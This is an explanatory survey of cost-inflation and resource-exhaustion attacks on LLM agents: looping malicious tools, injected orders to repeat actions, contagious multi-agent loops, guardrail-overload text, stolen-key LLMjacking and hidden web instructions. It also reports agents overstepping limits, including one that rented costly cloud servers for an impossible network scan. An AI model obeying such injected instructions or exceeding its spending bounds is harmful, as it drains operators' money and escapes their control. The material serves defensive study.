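The total damage could be large even if nobody lost much. If 10,000 people each used a tool in one session on the same day, it would cost them $7,150 in total, but each person would lose only 71.5 cents and might never investigate. An attacker who wanted to hurt one particular company would need that company to use the tool heavily, which a tool supplier cannot always arrange.

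An attack on one account would need many parallel sessions or much longer runs to cause a large loss quickly. In a test on Cerebras hardware, the researchers ran two attacked sessions at the same time and stopped each after two turns. Each session cost 0.3 cents. At the rate they measured, repeating these sessions would take 86 minutes to run up $10. At the rate they measured with the sessions spaced out, it would take more than 16 hours.

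Such an attack could run longer and cost more than $3.40, because the researchers capped turns and budget to protect their own accounts. In the earlier example with 25,000-token pages, a single run of 20 calls cost $47.90 without caching.

### Why figures from different studies cannot go in one ranking

A larger amplification factor can describe a smaller attack because papers calculate the factor differently. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) compare combined input and output with the total for the same tasks when the agent has only normal tools. Their largest factor is 142.4. In a later version of *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu divide the input for an attacked request by the input for a normal one, which gives factors from 2.74 to 16.40.

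| Study | Highest factor | What it counts | Baseline | Tokens used under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | Input | First call of the same session | 142,930, if the first call had 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output | The same queries with an honest tool | 57,255 |
| Lee and colleagues | 142.4 | Input and output | The same tasks with normal tools | 6.5 million |
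| Dong and Lu | 16.4 | Input | A normal request | 218,697 |

The attack with a factor of 142.4 used far more tokens than any other in the table. Even token counts do not rank the attacks fairly, because output, input and cached input have different prices. About 91% of the input in the last row was cached.

The two definitions with "input" also make similar behaviour look very different. Dong and Lu divide by a complete normal request, which removes the growth that also occurs in normal sessions and partly explains why their factors are so modest. They tested newer models in a working OpenClaw installation. At list prices without a caching discount, a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.9 to 28.6 cents, and one to Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 19 cents to $1.01, although the Claude run failed to deliver the result.

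Researchers also disagree about which tokens add most to the bill. Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens because they consider them the main source of cost and the growth of input secondary. Bai and colleagues found that input accounted for most of the cost of ordinary coding agents. Both can be right, because the split depends on the length of each reply and the number of calls.

Suppose a malicious tool makes a model write 10,000 tokens in each of six tool calls before it answers. The 60,000 output tokens cost $2.40 at $40 per million. The host keeps what the model wrote in the context, so the model rereads it on every later turn, for a total of 210,000 input tokens. Those cost another $1.68 at $8 per million without caching. Output costs more than rereading here, and good caching would make the gap much wider. For a search agent that writes a 50-token request and receives a 1,000-token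 page, input would cost more than output.

A useful comparison would run the same task on the same model and host, with a benign tool and with a malicious one, and measure the extra cost in dollars. None of the four factors measures this.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of the retained results themselves by running the same tasks with three rules for the host. The first kept every result in full. The second kept only the latest result and replaced earlier ones with a short note of their source. The third replaced earlier results with a summary of the facts, which the host produced by fixed rules without another model call.

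Each of the 12 tasks had two versions. In one, every new result repeated the facts found so far and added useless text, so the agent did not need the history. In the other, each step supplied a different record that the agent needed later. Testing both versions under three rules and with two providers required 144 planned sessions.

| Measure | Groq | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of keeping everything, compared with deleting | 22.3% | 35.9% |
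| Extra cost of keeping everything, compared with compressing | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| Tasks that needed the history: successes after deleting | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Tasks that needed the history: successes after compressing | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The costs come from the tasks that did not need the history. Keeping everything was more expensive in 47 of 48 task-by-task comparisons. In the exception, the agent wrote so much more after deletion that the extra output cost more than the saved input. The researchers ran each rule separately, so the percentages include such changes in behaviour as well as the price of rereading.

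The median difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session, or roughly $100 for a million sessions. The runs were short and the models cheap, and old results would add more to the bill in a longer run. The experiment is convincing evidence that retaining results raises the cost, but the percentages won't carry over to an agent that makes 40 or 100 calls.

Compression did so well partly because the researchers designed the tasks, and each result contained definite facts that fixed rules could extract. A host that retrieves arbitrary web pages may not know which sentence will matter later. Xiao and colleagues used a cheaper language model to remove useless, repeated or outdated text from earlier steps. In one case it cut a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 by dropping the list of passed tests. Over two sets of coding tasks, their method lowered total cost by 21.1% to 35.9% without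 making the agent less successful.

The range Xiao and colleagues report for savings is almost identical to the one Zhang and colleagues report for cost increases, but this is a coincidence. If keeping results raises the cost by 35.9%, removing them saves only 26.4%.

Deletion also does less harm in some settings than the 2 successes out of 12 suggest. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) replaced tool results more than ten turns old with a placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the average cost per coding task fell from $1.29 to $0.61, while the share of tasks solved rose slightly, from 53.4% to 54.8%. A coding agent can usually reopen a file if it needs something the host has hidden. Deletion still did harm in one of their five set-ups, where the share of tasks solved by Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on fell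 from 40.4% to 36.4%.

Some providers offer a setting that deletes old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends it for agents that use many tools and no longer need the old results. In Anthropic's 100-turn web search test, clearing the results cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have filled the context.

Deletion can interfere with caching, however. The provider can reuse stored text only up to the first change, so removing page 1 forces it to process everything after that page again. A host that removes one old result at every turn could lose much of its caching discount. Waiting to remove several at once would invalidate the cache less often, but the model would reread those results for a few more turns.

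A shorter history doesn't stop the calls either. If the summary of page 1 keeps the statement that more matches remain, the agent still has a reason to request page 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine compression with limits on context size, growth, calls and spending.

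## How can an attacker trap agents in loops?

An agent in an endless loop never gives a final answer, so it keeps running until it reaches a limit, fills the context or crashes. The cost of even short, cheap steps adds up, so an attacker who can keep the agent from finishing doesn't need long replies or hard puzzles.

### A loop in which every step makes sense

Suppose a library's agent has two tools. One updates and returns a book's catalogue record, and the other checks whether the book is on its shelf. The catalogue tool accepts a record as final only if the latest shelf check is newer, and the shelf tool accepts a check as final only if the record is newer. A reader asks whether an atlas is available.

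1. The agent calls the catalogue tool, which updates the record at 10:00 and reports that it needs a newer shelf check.
2. The agent calls the shelf tool, which finds the atlas at 10:01 and reports that it needs a newer catalogue record.
3. The agent calls the catalogue tool again. The new record, from 10:02, is newer than the shelf check, so the tool asks for another check.
4. The agent calls the shelf tool, which finds the atlas again at 10:03 and asks for another record.

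The record and the check would each have to be newer than the other, which is impossible. The agent has had the atlas's location since step 2, but every reply gives it a reason to make another call. The replies are all accurate, and each is different because the times change.

If the first input has 2,000 tokens and each reply adds 200, a hundred calls use 1.19 million input tokens. At $8 per million without caching, those tokens cost $9.52. A good model might detect the contradiction and answer the reader after a few calls. An attacker could create this loop by supplying only one of the tools, with a rule that conflicts with the other tool's rule. Two honest suppliers could also create it by accident.

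### What keeps an agent from stopping?

The library loop combines a completion condition that can never be met with tools that refer to each other in a circle. OverServe's status tool can cause a loop by itself, because new updates keep postponing a condition that could otherwise be met. Agents can also get stuck retrying a step that keeps failing, or answering each other's messages.

Hou, Wang and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for such loops (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026). Their program traces how the result of one step can lead back to another model or tool call, then checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole path. It reported 74 possible failures, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

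| What can repeat without an effective limit | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Many of these loops have an exit, but nothing guarantees that the program will reach it. In one project, the code keeps calling the model as long as the model requests tools. The model will usually stop, but a user or a web page can influence when. Another project's code asks a model for a plan and tries again whenever it cannot read the plan or rejects it, with no limit on attempts. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for a proper answer to the history and calls the model again, so each failed attempt makes the next one more expensive.

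A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and a second agent grades it and sends it back until it passes. The ten-turn limit applies to each draft, but nothing limits the number of drafts.

The 47 affected projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven more failures when they checked places flagged by other methods. They also excluded loops that depend only on the meaning of text, such as the library loop, because their program cannot detect these from code. However, they did not attack running systems, so some of the 68 loops may be hard to trigger in practice.

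An attacker who supplies an agent's model can also train it so that a hidden trigger makes it get stuck while using tools. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes this attack.

### Early attacks that told agents to repeat themselves

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to stop agents from finishing ordinary tasks. One attack made the agent repeat an action until it reached its limit, and another made it perform an irrelevant action. Most other early research on attacking agents focused on making them do something obviously harmful, such as stealing data.

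The experiment used 144 test cases and more than 300 tools in an emulator, where a language model simulated the tools' replies. The looping attack added an order to the end of the user's request, telling the agent to ignore its instructions and repeat its last action many times. The table shows how often the agents failed to complete their tasks.

| Model | Failures without an attack | Failures with the order to repeat |
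|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

Ordering GPT-3.5 to perform an irrelevant action raised its failure rate to only 26.4%. Paraphrasing the request or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols had almost no effect. Adding an optimised string of nonsense had little effect on the GPT models but raised Claude 2's failure rate to 20%.

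These rates don't measure how much the attack cost. The researchers relied mainly on the agent's own judgment of whether it had completed the task, and they did not report token use. An agent that gave up after one confused step would count as a failure, just like one that used every available turn.

The attack's success also depended heavily on where the order to repeat appeared. The researchers built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for data files. When the order was in the user's own request, it succeeded 90% of the time on the Gmail agent and 85% on the data agent. It succeeded 20% of the time when it was in an email and never when it was in a data file. An outsider who could only send text for the agent to read would therefore have had much less success than a malicious user.

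The models are now far out of date, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. But the attack had a basic weakness, because it gave the agent an order that conflicted with the user's task. The library tools and OverServe's status tool give the agent a reason to think another call is part of the task.

Even so, the models had trouble detecting the blunt order. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues asked a model whether the attacked requests could be harmful or break its rules, it flagged every request that tried to steal data but none of the looping attacks. When they asked about deliberate malfunction instead, it flagged 20% of the looping attacks.

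### Tools that send the agent back to the start

The attack with an amplification factor of 142.4 uses tools that send the agent in a circle. Lee and colleagues wrote 14 simple tools and spread them over three MCP servers. Some make the model repeat text, and some add side tasks such as researching the history of a problem. Others divide a review into stages called analysis, validation, refinement, verification and finalisation. The last stage returns a message that several more rounds are needed, and sends the agent back to the first stage.

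Although each stage resembles something a careful programmer might do, the tools' replies contain direct orders to call a particular tool next. A filter that looked for such orders might catch them, but Lee and colleagues did not test one.

They added the tools to Qwen-Code, a coding agent that already had 44 normal tools, and gave it seven programming problems. They ran each set-up five times. The table shows the averages per problem.

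| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Growth | Time, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 176 → 449 seconds |
| MiniMax M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 82 → 2,260 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 77 → 727 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 222 → 1,580 seconds |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 89 → 925 seconds |

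GLM-4.6 used 33.8 million tokens, five times as many as MiniMax M2, although its factor was smaller. If nearly all of those tokens were input, they would cost about $270 at $8 per million. Reading them from a cache at a twentieth of that price would cost about $14, plus storage.

A few extreme runs dominate these averages. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens, just over half its total for the seven problems. Several combinations of model and problem exhausted their budgets without producing any output. The budgets allowed up to 1,000 turns per session and chains of up to 20 tool calls in each turn. A host with a limit of 40 turns would have stopped the worst runs much earlier.

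The attacker also supplied 14 of the 58 tools available to Qwen-Code, about a quarter, whereas a real attacker might get only one or two accepted. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave a general-purpose agent the same 14 malicious tools plus 100 normal ones chosen at random for each task. Token use still rose by a factor of up to 14.6.

Adding normal tools did not necessarily weaken the attack. On the GPQA science questions, the factor for GLM-4.7 was 6.1 with only the malicious tools and 10.8 with both malicious and normal tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to normal tools break up the pattern and make the repetition less obvious, but they did not test this directly.

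The researchers tested only open-weight models because attacking commercial services could have broken the providers' rules. They therefore have no results for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Did making the model less wordy help?

Lee and colleagues tried NoWait, which shortens reasoning by blocking words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "verify", but it did not reliably prevent the loops. With NoWait on, the malicious tools still made DeepSeek V3.2 use 15.4 times as many tokens on competition mathematics and GLM-4.7 use 13.4 times as many on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The increase was small in some cases, such as 1.3-fold for Kimi on the mathematics problems. NoWait shortens what the model writes between tool calls, but each call can still lead to another. The researchers did not test stricter limits on turns or tool calls, which would address the loop more directly.

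The attack's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA without NoWait, most models' accuracy stayed between 90% and 102% of its normal level, although they used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. An owner who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the attack. On HumanEval, three models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. On the mathematics problems, three models' scores fell by 33 to 37 percentage points.

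Lee and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics tasks are affected more because they require repeated checking, and each check gives the tools another chance to redirect the agent. The agent may use up its budget before it finishes, or break a correct solution while making revisions prompted by the tools.

### Loops that fill the disk instead of the bill

An agent can also exhaust the machine it runs on. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built AgentDoS to find flaws that let a user fill an agent's memory or disk. AgentDoS uses directed fuzzing, which automatically generates test inputs to reach a chosen part of a program.

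AgentDoS first searches an agent's code for places where a user's request can make the agent store data without a size limit. It also checks whether the agent releases the data after one exchange, at the end of the session, or never. A language model then writes ordinary requests that might reach this code. AgentDoS scores each request by how close it gets and how much memory or disk space it uses, then has the model revise the best ones. If the agent stops responding, AgentDoS reports a flaw.

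Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen have received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed, by default 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk, so some attacks would take longer on a larger machine.

The flaws lie in ordinary code. One agent limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes. It also limited the number of turns in a session, but it kept the files after the session ended. An attacker could open a new session for each download and fill a 10-gigabyte disk with about 34 files. The model only chose the download tool and passed on the address, as the user had asked, so a more capable model would probably do the same.

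The model's choices matter more in another case, where an agent fetched every web address on a list the model had written and loaded each page into memory, even if the same address appeared a thousand times. A more cautious model might refuse to write such a list, but code that removed duplicates or limited the total size would work whatever the model wrote. After Luo and colleagues reported a flaw in AutoGPT, its developers limited each download to 100 megabytes and each working folder to a gigabyte. The program now also deletes the folder when the task ends.

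These attacks need not raise the token bill much. One agent kept every tool result in memory for the whole session but, by default, sent none of the earlier ones back to the model. An attacker could therefore fill the machine's memory without reaching the model's context limit. Padded search results, by contrast, raise the bill but take up little space on the machine.

Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the known flaws, but it may have found a smaller share of all the flaws. The known flaws were the 36 that AgentDoS found and two others, which came from a random sample of 103 of the roughly 2,000 places in the code that AgentDoS had not flagged. If the sample was typical, AgentDoS missed about 40 flaws and found only about half of all the flaws. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the agents may well have had many more flaws than the study found.

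### How a loop spreads between agents

Agents that work together can prompt each other to continue. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) demonstrates this with a shopping agent and a research agent. The shopping agent reads product reviews on websites that the attacker controls. The attacker uses one site to learn how the agents divide their work and another to present a false rule that agents in two different roles must verify the product. The shopping agent then passes the job to the research agent, which passes it back.

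The false rule becomes more convincing as the agents pass it between them. Each agent summarises what it has learned for the other, and the summaries gradually omit that the rule came from an untrusted website, so it starts to look like a requirement of the system. The agents keep passing the job to each other until they use up their allowed steps and the run crashes. This attack cannot work on a single agent because it has no other agent to pass the job to.

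*CORBA* (2025) describes a contagious attack, in which a message keeps an agent repeating useless instructions and also makes it forward the message to its neighbours. By the paper's mathematical definition, the attack eventually blocks every agent that the first victim can reach, directly or through other agents.

The network's structure determines which agents an attack can reach and how soon. Suppose ten agents form a chain in which each sends messages only to the next. An attack on the first agent reaches the last after nine steps, but an attack on the last agent doesn't spread. If nine workers instead exchange messages with one coordinator, an attack on any worker can reach all the other agents within two steps.

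Some agents will ignore the message. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that a looping attack passed from one Gmail agent to another in 30% of tests, and from a data agent under the attacker's direct control to a Gmail agent in 80%. If each step succeeded independently, the attack would get through three steps 2.7% of the time at the 30% rate and 51% of the time at the 80% rate.

An attack is more likely to spread to an agent that has more connections. An agent with five infected neighbours, each with an independent 30% chance of infecting it, would have an 83% chance of infection. Agents in a dense network also read more tokens. If ten agents each send a 200-token message to all the others, they read 18,000 new tokens per round in total, compared with 2,000 if each sends a message only to the next agent in a ring. A limit of 40 turns for each agent would still allow the ten agents to make 400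 model calls, so the group needs a shared limit as well.

Shared memory could carry an attack between agents that never exchange messages. An agent might save the false verification rule in a common file, and others might follow it days later. The experiments in *Breaking Agents* are somewhat reassuring, though they covered only each agent's own memory. After a successful attack, the agents behaved normally on ten new instructions, even with the attack still in their history. Planting false records in memory also failed. But those attacks stored orders to repeat an action or examples of confused behaviour, which an agent can easily recognise as irrelevant to a new task. A false rule about how to do the work might last longer.

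Loops between agents also occur without such an attack. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, Discord and files, found that the agents were prone to conversational loops that used up resources. In response to harmless requests, they also readily started background programs with no stopping condition. A limit on conversation turns might not stop such a program, because it can keep running after the conversation ends.

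### When many agents wait for one checker

An attack can also disrupt a group of agents without spreading between them. Some systems use a guardrail, a second model that checks each action for safety before the agent carries it out. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that text in a web page or document can make the guardrail reason for a very long time.

Puzzles like those in OverThink hardly affect a guardrail, because its task is to judge an action, not to solve problems in a document. Six earlier attacks increased the guardrail's token use by at most a factor of 1.2. Zhou, Wang and colleagues instead used text that looked like part of the safety analysis, which increased token use 13- to 63-fold on eight models they had not used to develop the attack.

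The agent must wait for the checker's decision and may need another for its next action. If the poisoned document stays in the context, the checker may have to reread it each time. In tests on complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 times the normal length for a desktop agent, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web agent and 148 times for a group of agents.

When several agents share a checker, one poisoned request can leave them all waiting behind it. An agent can therefore stall without reading the poisoned document or receiving a message from the agent that did. Separating the agents' conversations would not help unless each agent also had its own checker or a reserved share of a common one.

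If the checker has a token limit, the system must either allow or block an action when the checker reaches that limit. If it allows the action, an attacker can use a long analysis to get an unsafe action through. If it blocks the action, the attacker can stop legitimate work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models could produce longer analyses because they followed the misleading structure more closely.

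### Which loops would the owner notice?

The shopping and research agents fail visibly because their runs end with an error and no result. The owner can check the record and see two agents passing the same job back and forth. A crash also ends the spending, unless the host automatically restarts the task.

Even when a failure is visible, an innocent user can appear to have caused it. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills most of an agent's memory or disk and then leaves. The next user's ordinary request needs more space than remains and triggers a crash.

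Loops that seem to make progress are harder to recognise. A simple check for identical calls would catch an agent that repeats one action a hundred times, but it could miss the library loop, where every call produces a new time, and Lee and colleagues' review tools, where the agent submits a revised solution at each stage. To catch these, a monitor would have to check whether the new information brings the agent closer to finishing the user's task. In the library example, a new time does not help, because the reader only wanted to know whether the atlas was on the shelf.

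The less noticeable loop can cost more in the long run. If a hidden loop adds 50 cents to each of 1,000 requests a day and the answers stay correct, the owner loses $500 a day. The hundred-call library loop costs $9.52 a run, so it would have to run 53 times a day to cost as much, and readers would probably complain well before it happened that often.

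## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have run up model bills of more than $100,000 in a day by using stolen account access rather than text or tools that keep an agent busy. Press reports often discuss these thefts alongside misused chatbots and runaway agents because all three produce unexpected bills. In very few of these cases was anyone trying to waste the victim's money.

### Stolen access

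In the Sourcegraph incident that OWASP cites, an engineer at the company accidentally published a key with administrator rights in July 2023, according to Sourcegraph's *Security update*. Almost seven weeks later, someone used the key to make a new account an administrator. That person or an associate released an app that let anyone with a free Sourcegraph account send requests to the language model behind the company's service. Users asked the intruder to raise their usage limits, and the app and its instructions drew nearly 2 million views. Sourcegraph noticed the jump in use and removed the intruder's access within seven hours.

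Limits on free accounts did not help because the intruder could change them. The app's users wanted free answers, and the cost to Sourcegraph was a side effect.

Taking over someone else's paid access to a language model is called LLMjacking. The cloud-security company Sysdig described it in May 2024, after attackers used a flaw in a common web framework to steal cloud credentials. The AI Incident Database records Sysdig's estimate that victims could lose up to $46,000 a day, though this was not an observed bill. MSSP Alert reports that in July 2024 Sysdig saw 80,000 calls in three hours, which cost the victim $24,000 to $30,000. That works out to 30 to 38 cents a call. The database lists 61,000 calls for the three-hour burst and 15,000 for another surge two weeks later, so the 80,000 figure may combine the two.

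The sums have since grown. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat intelligence group and its incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on cases that Mandiant investigated. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a higher figure than Google's own summary, which refers to hundreds of thousands of dollars. These figures are charges, so a victim may lose less if the provider cancels part of the bill.

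A theft can also go unnoticed because the victim isn't paying. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had used $600,000 in model credits. A researcher running agents on a personal cloud server had accidentally exposed METR's key in March. The Stack reports that METR had free access to the models, so it had no bill to check and no natural limit on use. Its staff were used to strange errors from large evaluations and early versions of models, so they did not take the errors as a sign of heavy use.

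### Did any of the thieves want to raise the bill?

The security company CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which attackers generate model use to harm the victim financially. Shivam (2026) reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that cost harvesting was the most common way of causing damage in CrowdStrike's data for the year to June 2026. If that is right, attacks meant to inflate a bill are already happening, although the attackers first break into an account.

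The evidence that attackers intend to run up victims' bills is weak, however. CrowdStrike classified the activity it saw using MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cost harvesting made up at most 8% of the total, which is the share for all techniques that cause damage. The figures also count techniques rather than financial losses. A thief who resells access and a saboteur who wants to bankrupt the victim both send many requests, so an analyst may be unable to tell them apart.

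The one case that Shivam describes in detail looks like resale of stolen access. In May 2026, an attacker used a stolen cloud key to send nearly 200,000 requests to a company's models in two minutes before the provider slowed the traffic. The requests varied in length and went to several models, and many appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. The attacker also sent small test requests to check that the service was still available. Someone who only wanted to waste the company's money would have less reason to do this.

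People who resell access to AI models can readily find buyers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack accounts or exploit free trial credits and sell the access at a profit. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls some of these businesses "transfer stations". They pass customers' requests to leading models at a discount. They would lose money if they bought tokens at full price, so many use stolen credentials.

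### Free riding on company chatbots

If a company's support chatbot is open to the public, a stranger can use the model behind it without a stolen key. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that people got Amazon's customer service bot to write a short program and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO reproduced the examples.

The best-known example is less certain. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes a developer who turned the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding assistant and told others how to do the same elsewhere. Chipotle told CIO that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that its bot does not use generative AI and cannot write code. The apparent author of the post did not reply to CIO, and Chipotle did not answer follow-up questions.

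Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted by CIO, estimates that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that unrelated or unusually complex requests could account for a quarter or more of a chatbot's cost if they made up 5% to 8% of its traffic.

These estimates are consistent, but the money involved can be small. At $40 per million tokens, 250 tokens cost 1 cent and 2,000 cost 8 cents. A company with 100,000 ordinary chats a month would pay $1,000. If 5% of those chats were programming requests instead, it would pay $1,350, and the free riders would account for 30% of the bill. The extra $350 would be less with a cheaper model. Neither Kale nor Gogia gives evidence that free riders make up 5% of any company's traffic.

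Others quoted by CIO doubt that the problem is serious. Justin St-Maurice asks why anyone would use a support bot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that free versions have limits that many support bots lack. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner says most large organisations either have a flat-rate plan or run their own models, so the extra questions are unlikely to cost them much.

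Free riders stop when they get their answer, but an attacker trying to raise the bill could keep going, and could send puzzles like ReasoningBomb's, at an average of 75 cents each. Free riding shows that some companies are vulnerable to such an attack, but not that anyone has carried one out.

### The agent that tried to scan a hobby network

In May 2026, an agent ran up an Amazon cloud bill of $6,531.30 while trying to map DN42, a network where hobbyists practise using the technology that carries internet traffic. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the network's side. The agent asked the network's volunteers to register it, saying its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. They told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

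Later that day, the agent proposed to scan every address in the block fd00::/8 once an hour and started five large Amazon servers for the job, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). The block contains about 1.3 × 10³⁶ addresses. Even at a billion addresses a second, which is faster than the planned connection could manage, one scan would take about 40 billion billion years. The operator shut the agent down within 24 hours, and Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894.

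Some of the waste in this case was deliberate, though it all began as an accident and is often described as one. Lan Tian recounts that DN42 members agreed to waste the agent's tokens and increase its operator's Amazon bill. They also tried tarpits, which feed an automated reader endless useless text.

This makes DN42 the closest public case to a denial-of-wallet attack that works through text. The members had no password for the operator's accounts, but they wanted the agent to spend money and influenced it by replying to it. It's hard to say how much of the bill they caused, because the agent had already proposed an impossible scan and rented servers for it. The bill was for cloud services, and any charge for the model's tokens would have been extra, so a limit on tokens alone might not have stopped the spending.

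A spending alert might also have come too late. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's activity log records the start of a server within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. The same delay helps thieves. InfoQ reports that one stolen key produced a $14,000 bill for model use, and that such a burst can run for hours before an automatic budget control takes effect.

### A catalogue of 63 budget overruns

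Ordinary faults also make agents overspend. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports of such faults from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Khan searched the bug reports of 21 popular projects for building or running agents, using terms such as "cost", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 results.

Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. The catalogue sorts all 110 by cause.

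| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Missing or wrong information about cost | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No overall budget control | 12 |
| Agents handing work to many other agents | 11 |
| Settings for the model provider silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Retries are the largest group here, as they were among the faults that Hou and colleagues found by searching code. The exact counts are less reliable, because a second person who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately with the first (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two agreed much better (0.84) on whether a report described a bug, a request or a maintainer's comment.

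One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which makes up most of the dollar losses in the catalogue. Another user spent $235 in four days when Anthropic's Claude Code got stuck in a loop while compacting its conversation history. A report could qualify without a dollar figure if it described how the overrun happened, so the catalogue is better evidence of how agents overspend than of how much they overspend.

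An attacker could use some of these faults. One report describes a single image, encoded as text, that overflowed the context 31-fold. In another report, a model call meant to observe an agent's work read up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $16 at $8 per million. An outsider who could supply the image, or get the agent to use many tools, might trigger the same faults on purpose.

The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects and reports that already mentioned budgets or costs. As a check, Khan chose 20 other projects by popularity and read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports. These contained 63 possible cases, coincidentally the same number as in the catalogue, across 12 of the projects. This suggests the problem isn't confined to the projects in the catalogue, but only one person judged the cases, many from just the title and first comment.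 Neither search covered closed commercial products or companies that keep their bug reports private.

It also cannot rule out attacks. None of the eight causes involves an attacker, but none of the search terms was designed to find one. If a hostile web page made an agent retry a step all night, the user would see a retry loop and might well report it as a bug.

### Pages written to waste an agent's resources

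Some people publish text meant to make AI systems waste computation. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, examines hidden instructions on real websites. One, in an article about accessibility settings on a personal site, told any AI reader to print a single word five million times. If a model followed this instruction in full, the output would cost at least $200 at $40 per million tokens, but an output limit would stop it long before that.

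Unit 42 rates this kind of instruction as low severity and describes the intent behind low-severity instructions as playful, protective or non-malicious. It gives its highest severity rating to a page containing instructions for agents to delete files and run a command that could crash the machine.

Google found a website that tries to lure AI readers to a second page, which sends an endless stream of text. Google suggests the site's author may have hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts. The effect on the token bill would depend on how the agent's host application handles the page. If the application waits for the whole page and then gives up, the model never sees the text and the owner pays for little more than the failed call. If it passes on whatever has arrived so far, that text enters the context and adds to the bill.

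These pages are deliberate attempts to exhaust an AI system with crafted content, but neither has a known victim or a known financial cost. The searches that found them also cover only part of the problem. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched saved copies of public web pages for known prompt injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. That method should find explicit instructions, but it could easily miss an OverThink decoy, which looks like an exercise, and it wouldn't cover a malicious tool's replies or the instructions in a skill.

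### Who would gain from it?

Criminals probably prefer stolen keys mainly because they can profit from them. A thief with a key can sell the model access the victim pays for, but when a malicious tool prolongs an agent's work, the victim's money goes to the model provider and the attacker gets nothing. Stolen keys can also produce much larger charges. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the median attacked session cost 71.5 cents, so an attacker would need about 140,000 such sessions to cause the $100,000 of charges that some thieves caused in a day.

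A malicious tool can make a victim's agent do work for the attacker, as LeechHijack does, but this is inefficient and works only while the agent is running. By contrast, a reseller with a stolen key can answer customers' requests immediately, using any model available to the account.

A saboteur could attack without profiting from the victim's tokens. A competitor, for example, might want to make a small company's fixed-price service too expensive to run. The malicious customer in *OverServe* would need only a subscription. The target would have to pay by the token, and the saboteur would risk being identified as a customer or supplier.

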